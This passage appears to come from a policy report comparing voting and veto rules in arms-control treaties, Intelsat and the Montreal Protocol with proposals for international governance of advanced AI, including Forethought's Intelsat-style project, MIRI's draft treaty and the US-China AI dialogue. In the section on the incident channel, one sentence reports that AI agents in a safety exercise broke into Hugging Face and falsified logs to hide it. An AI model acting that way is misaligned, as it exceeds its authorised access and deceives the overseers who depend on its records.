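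The percentage overstates progress, because every agreed paragraph is provisional until the members accept the whole report. They still disagree about export controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between countries that want easier access to biological technology and countries that insist on the right to refuse a sale. Russia and Iran have raised the most general objections. In August the United States also resisted letting bodies outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer members.

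Delegates also disagree about the consensus rule and whether the new bodies the group wants to create should follow it. At the February session some delegates called consensus the basis of multilateral work, while others worried that it gives each country a veto (CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026)). At the treaty's annual meetings, for example, Russia has objected since 2022 to the rules on how observers may take part, so the members have been unable to adopt rules of procedure and have met only for formalities.

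The treaty's nearly 190 members would practically never decide unanimously if each government made up its mind independently. Only a few delegations are holding out, which shows how much the others have already given up. On inspections, for example, the draft mainly provides for another working group to discuss them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse if members reached no agreement in December. A few delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice.

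Guthrie defends the treaty, giving it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century in the way many experts feared. Military doubts about weapons that are hard to aim and may infect their users probably helped too.

The consensus rule had a similar effect on the November 2026 talks in Geneva about autonomous weapons. Most countries supported work towards a new treaty, but the conference only extended the discussions for two years, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

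### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

Governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons avoided negotiating by consensus. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to hold a negotiating conference under the Assembly's rules, so that no single country could block the text. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. On 7 July 2017, after two sessions in less than four months, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

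The treaty took effect in January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another country station them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. They must also help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, fewer than the 122 states that had voted to adopt it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference, which ended on 4 December, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

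Supporters want to build a norm, a shared belief that owning nuclear weapons is shameful as well as dangerous. They never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. As more countries join, supporters expect banks to stop financing the weapons' makers, voters in democracies to ask questions, and allies to become less willing to host American bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in 2025 that joining sends "an important signal to the international community" (The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025)).

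Opponents reply that the treaty binds only countries without the weapons. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and that their legal obligations had not changed. A treaty does not itself bind states that haven't joined. Its rules can sometimes become customary law, which does bind them, but a state that objects consistently from the start is usually exempt, and the three governments were making their objection clear. Most of the parties had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they mainly gave up the possibility of hosting another country's weapons or assisting with them.

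Campaigners still see signs of the treaty's influence. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, noted that Britain opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans shortly before the 2026 conference, and that France widened its compensation law for test victims the same week. Even if the treaty contributed to these decisions, they concern past tests and don't change either country's arsenal. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly expects the number to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

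Supporters' favorite precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, because several countries outside it stopped exporting mines. Since 2025, however, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty because they fear Russia. A norm can evidently restrain governments that have little need for a weapon, but it has less effect on those that think they need one.

### Writing the rules and running the body

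Negotiators needed consensus to write the chemical weapons treaty, so the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto its terms. Once both had accepted the text, members could run the treaty's organisation by two-thirds votes.

| Treaty | Writing the rules | Decisions afterwards | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Consensus | Two thirds | Joined and destroyed declared stocks |
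| Biological weapons inspections | Consensus | No inspection body | United States rejected the text in 2001 |
| Nuclear ban | Two thirds | Two thirds if consensus fails | All nuclear-armed states stayed out |

Voting rules do not explain everything in the table. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had little military need for chemical weapons, since each could deter the other with nuclear ones. Inspectors could also recognise a chemical plant more easily than a suspicious laboratory. No voting rule would have persuaded the nuclear powers to disarm in 2017, and a consensus rule would only have given them a reason to attend and block the text.

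The rules made more difference once a treaty was in force. Russia was outvoted on the OPCW's Syria decisions in 2018 and 2021, but its objection about observers was enough to keep the biological treaty's members from holding a proper annual meeting. Majority voting depended on an earlier agreement among the powers, however, and that agreement can weaken. When Russia ratified the chemical treaty in 1997, it could expect to sit on the Council more or less permanently, but it has now lost four elections in a row.

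## Weighted votes and double majorities in Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol

The voting rules of Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol fall between the Security Council's vetoes and the equal votes of the weapons treaties. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave members votes on its board according to how much they used the network. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gives each country one vote but requires separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries.

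### Comsat's majority in 1964

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. The United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. It wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. It kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* lists 17 states at the final conference in July 1964, none of them from the Soviet bloc.

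Each Intelsat member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives Comsat 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so Comsat, which also managed the system, could make them alone.

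Decisions on fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member, the Americans' Comsat, plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% in all. Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan had 69.5% between them, so they needed some European votes. But if the members had not decided after 60 days, the extra margin for the most urgent matters, such as launches, fell to 8.5 points, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. A united Europe could therefore delay the first satellites for two months but could not stop them if those three sided with the Americans. Comsat could block anything, because the other members had only 39% between them.

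New members could receive up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share therefore could not fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%.

The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system and because the terms were temporary. The agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements that would give all members a say over general policy. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the signing, and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

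### The settlement of 1973

Talks on the permanent terms began in February 1969 and lasted 27 months, while the membership grew from 69 to 79. American officials worried about giving a plenary too much power. A declassified memo in the US National Archives warned that an assembly whose votes were not weighted by use might decide against the largest users, particularly the United States.

*Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971) divided the organization's work among several bodies. Each government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, where substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority, but the Assembly could only make recommendations on general policy. The telephone companies and ministries that used the system met separately, also with one vote each, to set general rules on matters such as charges. A Board of Governors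 approved the budgets and contracts and ran the satellites.

The Board had about twenty governors for the larger users, plus up to five for regional groups of small ones. Each governor's votes depended on use of the system, up to 40% of the total. The Board redistributed any excess equally among the other governors. If Comsat's use had entitled it to 52%, for example, each of 19 other governors would have gained about 0.6 percentage points.

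The Board could pass a substantive decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. If there were 20 governors and the American one held 40% of the votes, the United States would need at least three others with a further 26.7% to pass a proposal by the first route. If it opposed a proposal, the other governors could not reach two thirds, but any 17 of them could pass it by the second. The United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three other governors joined it.

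In May 1971, 73 of the 79 members approved the agreement, four abstained and none voted against, according to the American Presidency Project. It took effect in February 1973. Under its terms, it could do so only after two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the old voting shares, had joined (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). Comsat still had more than half of those shares, so the United States could have kept the 1964 terms in force by refusing to join.

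### Why the United States gave up its majority

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation, said one reason was that Comsat's managers knew other countries' use of the system was growing faster than Comsat's, so its share would fall anyway (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). The United States had also promised new terms in 1964, and breaking that promise would have spoiled the goodwill it had set up Intelsat to win. By 1971 the United States had made the most important early choice, a type of satellite that could serve poor countries through fairly simple ground stations. Comsat also stayed on as technical manager for six more years.

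The United States also had influence because Western Europe needed its rockets to launch large communications satellites. European governments wanted to set up regional systems, and under the draft agreement the Assembly would judge whether such a system would seriously harm Intelsat's business. In January 1971, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson noted in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that the draft did not say what would happen if neither a favourable nor an unfavourable finding won two thirds of the votes.

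Johnson proposed to treat the lack of a favourable finding as an unfavourable one. If all 79 members voted, a European satellite with 50 supporters would count as rejected, because it needed two thirds, or 53 votes. The United States would promise in advance to launch only satellites that won two thirds, and Johnson saw only the remotest chance of a satellite doing so against American opposition.

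This influence did not last. The Assembly's findings were only recommendations, and the agreement set no penalty for ignoring them. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, on condition that its owners not use it commercially. Europe then built its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### Intersputnik and privatisation

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join Intelsat, including the Soviet Union, which attended the 1969 conference as an observer, according to the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements' *List of Documents* (1969). But most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so a vote based mainly on international use would have given Moscow little influence over a system that an American company managed. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik. Its agreement, printed in the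 East German law gazette *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1972), called on its board to seek unanimity. Intersputnik remained small, and by 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat's satellites without being a member.

Intelsat's later problems came mostly from competition. Countries set up domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Washburn had correctly predicted that cables would be the greater threat.

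Intelsat had to charge every country the same price for the same service. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had few competitors. Rich countries lost interest in paying for this, and after the Cold War the United States had less need to win over developing countries with satellites. Intelsat moved some of its business into a separate company in 1998. *Developments in International Telecommunications* (Lyall, 1998) describes this change as a response to modern conditions. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

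Intelsat adapted to shifts in power better than the Security Council did. It recalculated voting shares as use changed, so members did not have to amend the treaty or persuade a great power to give up a seat. But this worked because telephone traffic was easy to measure and most members agreed that heavier users should have more votes.

### Two majorities for the ozone layer

The voting rules of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 also took use into account at first. Parties could tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote if the supporters represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States and the European Community together consumed more than half of the world's supply, so they could block a decision that both opposed.

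The UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced the consumption test. Of the parties voting, a proposal now needs the support of two thirds overall, a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The developing group consists of countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person, and the treaty gave them an extra ten years to comply.

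The ozone treaty's old voting test had a flaw that Intelsat's did not. Intelsat's members wanted satellite use to grow, but the treaty was meant to bring consumption of the chemicals down to zero. As rich countries stopped using them, countries that were slower to stop would have accounted for a growing share of the remaining consumption. The old test would eventually have let those countries block stricter limits.

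The treaty now has 198 parties, about 148 of them in the developing group. The European Union is a party too, but it votes in place of its 27 members and not in addition to them. This leaves 197 votes, and if all the parties take part, the three tests work as follows:

| Test | Votes needed | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all 197 | 132 | 66 |
| Majority of 148 developing countries | 75 | 74 |
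| Majority of 49 others | 25 | 25 |

Under the Montreal Protocol, no country can block a decision alone, but the EU's 27 members can if they vote together. The United States would need 24 allies among the 49 developed countries. The requirement for a separate majority of developing countries makes no difference when everyone votes, because even with all 49 developed countries in favour, a proposal needs 83 developing countries to reach 132 votes, and 83 is already a majority of them. The requirement matters only when many developing countries are absent, and it mattered more in 1990, when fewer had joined.

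The groups can also become outdated. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are now rich but still vote in the developing-country group. In practice, parties have agreed on new limits by consensus, so the voting rule mostly affects how long a small minority can resist a decision.

### Stricter limits without new ratification

The most unusual feature of the Montreal Protocol is that such a decision can bind every party, including those that voted against it. This happens when parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that adjustments normally take effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties, and shows that parties used this procedure again in 1999 for methyl bromide, a pesticide.

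The London meeting of June 1990 changed the treaty by both adjustment and amendment. The first adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment added new chemicals and the new voting rule. It needed twenty ratifications, took effect only in August 1992, and bound only the countries that ratified it.

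States accept being outvoted more easily when the subject is narrow. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol can change how much countries must cut a listed chemical and by when, but it cannot add a new chemical, and a country that dislikes the result can leave the treaty on a year's notice. By contrast, the Security Council itself chose the subject of Resolution 1540 and gave states no way to opt out.

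The 1990 amendment also required rich countries to pay into a new Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs that developing countries faced in replacing the chemicals. The two groups nevertheless have seven members each on the fund's executive committee. If consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. With all 14 members voting, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members from one group can block a project.

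The treaty also protects developing countries that cannot meet their limits because they have not received enough money or technology. Once such a country notifies the other parties, they cannot start proceedings against it until they have considered its case. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, probably more because of the fund than the voting rule, since the fund paid for something they would otherwise have had to buy.

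### An Intelsat for AI

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that Intelsat gave the United States control of the early decisions and gave its allies technology and some influence. They also argue that negotiators finished the first agreement quickly because they were few and left the hardest questions for later.

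Their study left the voting shares open. A follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), suggests 52% for the United States and 15% to be shared by eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They were chosen for their intelligence ties with the United States or their role in making chips. Another 10% would be shared among all countries that agreed not to train the largest models themselves. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote.

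A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Can it decide ordinary matters alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
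| Can it block major decisions alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

The second condition for major decisions, the founders' separate approval, may matter more than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. That would give the United States two thirds by itself, and only the other founders could restrain it. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires two thirds of the votes and omits the second condition.

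The United States might agree to such a project to share the enormous cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. It depends on allies more than it did in the 1960s, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such equipment or sell it to China. Those threats would also hurt the allies, but governments might take the risk if they expected AGI soon and feared having no say over it.

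AI's military value is a serious obstacle. Intelsat could leave military communications largely to the armed forces, which launched their own satellites. The AI project could not separate civilian and military uses as easily, because a model that writes software for a bank may also be able to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States might refuse to share such technology, and suggest giving full access only to a few close allies. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but most members would be investing in a project whose main product they could not inspect.

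China could join the project, but not as a founder. Countries that trained very large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions exempted non-members that could show they complied with its limits, and never had to work against a major economy. China has its own AI companies and a large home market, so it would be a far stronger rival than Intersputnik was to Intelsat. Forethought lists racing or conflict among the risks of a project without China.

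It may also be hard to find buyers for the remaining 23%. Intelsat's smaller members received a telephone service that nobody else offered, free use of its inventions, and a chance to win contracts. A government that bought 2% of the AI project would get a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but the United States could outvote it on every ordinary question. That might not bother investors who expected very large profits, but governments that wanted influence would have less reason to buy unless they thought they would otherwise be shut out altogether.

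Like the 1964 agreement, the proposed treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Europeans could wait for better terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that an American lead in AI might grow instead, which would give the United States less reason to accept a smaller share later. Forethought would protect the other founders by giving each of them a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches could not make the United States give up its 52% share.

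## Proposals for a small council to govern advanced AI

In the Intelsat-style project, the United States and its partners would build very advanced AI together. Other proposals would use a small group of states mainly to hold such work back. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis combined both aims in an early proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though the three did not try to show that governments would accept it. The consortium resembled the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

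Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) gave much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty and commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would postpone it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely.

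### The MIRI draft

The draft would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models that companies already know how to build. The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

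Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General for four years. The Director-General would lead a technical body that tracks chips, monitors data centres and proposes changes to the limits. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

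The Director-General may change some limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If researchers found a training method that needed only a tenth of the usual computation, the Director-General could cut the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ the same day. If China approved the cut and the United States did not, the old limit would return after thirty days. Article III does not say whether the Director-General could then impose the same cut again.

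The United States and China would have another veto outside the Council. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve any training run between the two thresholds before it began. A French company training a medium-sized model in Paris would therefore need American and Chinese approval. The article names the two countries and does not mention the Council, so a state that joined the Council later would not gain this veto.

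The other parties would have no plenary. The Council could invite some of them to its debates and show them secret information, but they would not vote. Each would also have a representative in the technical division that decides which research is too dangerous, though either Council member could veto changes to its rules. Only Council members would pay the regular budget. This would make joining cheaper for other countries but deprive them of the influence that contributors to a budget usually have.

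### Why only two members

Scher and colleagues chose this structure to reflect the distribution of power, since most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore have to join the treaty first, and nearly all other states soon afterwards.

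They keep the Council small so that few governments have to agree before it can change the rules. But they leave the final membership to negotiation, because they expect other strong states to join the treaty only if it serves their interests.

Deadlock is less dangerous in this two-member, consensus-based Council because the treaty itself bans large training runs by default. If the members never agreed on anything, the ban would stay in place, and neither government could loosen it alone.

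The ban could still weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months. Scher and colleagues propose to prevent this by restricting research on better training methods and allowing only listed techniques in the runs that need approval. If those restrictions failed, the Council would have to lower the limit, and either member could block the change.

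A deadlocked Council also could not adopt a budget or appoint a new Director-General. The ban would then remain in force with fewer people to check it, much as has happened with the UN's sanctions on Iran since September 2025.

### Comparison with the nuclear agency's board

According to the commentary on Article III, the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". That board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, not the NPT. Both it and the council supervise inspectors who work under a Director-General, but they otherwise have little in common.

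| | MIRI's Executive Council | IAEA Board | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 at first | 35 | 15 |
| Elected members | None | 22 | 10 |
| Members with a veto | All | None | 5 |
| Plenary | None | General Conference | General Assembly |
| Who pays the regular budget | Council members | All agency members | All UN members |

If the IAEA's Board had used the MIRI draft's consensus rule, Russia or China could have stopped it from reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. The proposed Council is closer to the Security Council without its elected members than to the IAEA's Board.

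Inspections raise a similar problem. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Article III of their draft makes its own Council responsible for approving inspections. If that Council's ordinary consensus rule applied, an American or Chinese government accused of cheating could block an inspection of its own data centres.

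The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which they also cite, is a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance, and their inspectors could monitor certain former missile factories for thirteen years. The MIRI draft also lets the United States and China use their own satellites, intelligence services and inspectors, so each could still learn what the other was doing after a veto in the Council. Most other countries could not check for themselves and would depend on what the two chose to tell them.

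### A core group of sixteen

A less ambitious proposal starts from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Britain invited 28 participants, including Kenya, Brazil and China, but only a smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a further statement on safety testing. France expected more than 90 countries at the Paris summit of February 2025. Before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) worried in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that such growth would make agreement harder and distract the summits from the most capable systems.

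Velasco and colleagues recommended two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of leading countries would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, and the main AI companies might attend as observers. In Track 2, a wider group of invited countries would discuss how AI could serve the public. Track 1 members would also run the whole series, deciding who could host and helping to choose the guests for Track 2. Velasco and colleagues expected that excluding most states from the core group would speed up agreement. They also argued that poorer countries already had a voice on AI in other international bodies.

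Velasco and colleagues admit that deciding which countries count as "AI-leading" is "not straightforward". They suggest looking at a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its experts and its regulations. These measures can conflict, since a country may have strict regulations but no leading company. Their provisional list has sixteen members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

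Six of the sixteen Track 1 members are the EU and five of its member states, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Kenya is not on the list, although it was then one of only ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes. Summits would rotate among regions where feasible, but only Track 1 countries could bid to host, so no African or Latin American country could host one until the core group admitted it. Velasco and colleagues propose reviewing the criteria periodically but do not say what vote would admit a new member.

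In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. This somewhat supports the view that a very broad agenda can lose important participants. But both countries would also have been in the core group, where they could have refused to sign just as easily.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments in MIRI's proposed Council, have begun to talk about AI, though slowly. Xi Jinping appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel at a meeting near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any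 American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The next formal talks came in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

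The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

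For the channel to work, each government first needs a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to a website in either country. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to set the threshold higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

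In September the White House said that the U.S.-China AI dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the session's date as the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. It is unclear whether the session took place.

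The presidents met again in Shenzhen before that date. Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes their agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. An unwritten promise is hard to check, and each government can later give its own account of what it meant.

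Limiting these talks to two countries has therefore not made them quick. Nearly three years after the first meeting, the two governments had agreed on a channel but had published no rules for using it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He adds that talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding binding limits in stages, so the dialogue is compatible with their plan, although neither government has adopted the plan.

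### Frontier AI in the Security Council

The United States and China also discuss AI in the UN Security Council, which held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, under a British presidency. China supported a central role for the UN in setting guiding principles, while Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI. At another debate in September 2025, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI.

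The Council held a briefing on frontier AI on 23 September 2026, the day before China announced that it had held its first AI dialogue with the United States. A briefing lets members state their views but creates no obligations. To go further, the Council would need US consent, and President Trump has said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. His promise of joint guardrails with Xi suggests that he objects less to limits he negotiates himself, where no third country has a vote.

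### Objections to a two-member council

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could agree to raise the thresholds for their own benefit, or exempt their own projects, while inspectors continued to monitor everyone else. A country that left the treaty in protest would lose the right to buy AI chips from its members. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could give control of superintelligence to perhaps one to ten people at a private company.

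Rivalry between Council members also gives the other parties some protection, since each member would have reason to refuse an exemption that helped its competitor. It protects them less against an exemption that helped both. The treaty could let the Council tighten limits by itself but require approval from a majority of the other parties to loosen them. This would slow a return to normal development, but speed matters much less for loosening a limit than for tightening one.

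More immediately, both governments may refuse serious limits. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and in mid-November his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they hope that a better understanding of the danger will change this. The reaction to Mythos shows that a single model can change a government's attitude within weeks, though so far it has led to talks but no limits.

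But if both leading states refuse, a universal body would do little better than a small council. Its members could vote for limits, as states voted to ban nuclear weapons in 2017, but could not make those two states comply. This objection therefore applies to any treaty on frontier AI, whatever the size of its governing body.

One argument for including more states is that they control parts of the supply chain for AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues treat this concentration as an advantage, because inspectors would have few factories to watch. But it also means that the Council would depend on Taiwan,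 the Netherlands and South Korea, none of which would have a seat on it.

Taiwan is the hardest case, since China claims it as its own territory and would not let it join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement Taiwan has under the nuclear treaty. Taiwan is not a party but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. This could work for inspections, but Taiwan would have no formal say in limits on its most important industry.

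Control of a vital supply does not always give a country much independence. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China after American pressure. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join the treaty for similar reasons, helped by access to chips and, if necessary, the threat of sanctions. Pressure may work less well on people and data centres, which are easier to move than a chip factory. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most dangerous research, which would make them easier to monitor but also very valuable to a country outside the treaty. According to The Straits Times, the American restrictions of November 2026 already also cover data centres in third countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

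The chemical weapons treaty combined a deal between two powers with a vote for every member. The MIRI draft has such a deal but doesn't give every member a vote. Adding a plenary would give chip-making countries a reason other than fear of sanctions to support the system, although Washington and Beijing might reject a treaty that let others outvote them.

Finally, a council of two has no other members to mediate or keep it working when the two quarrel. The current dialogue is especially vulnerable because it takes place within trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt discussion of an AI emergency. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

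The INF Treaty shows that two hostile governments can maintain a detailed agreement for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the treaty survived the Soviet collapse. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and Russia followed. Support from other countries could not have saved the treaty, because it restrained only American and Russian missiles. The MIRI draft would restrain nearly every country, and a quarrel between the two Council members could leave all the others bound by limits that nobody could update.

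## AI bodies open to every state

Most governments would have no vote in MIRI's two-member Council or in the core group of sixteen, and most had no part in earlier agreements on AI. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none.

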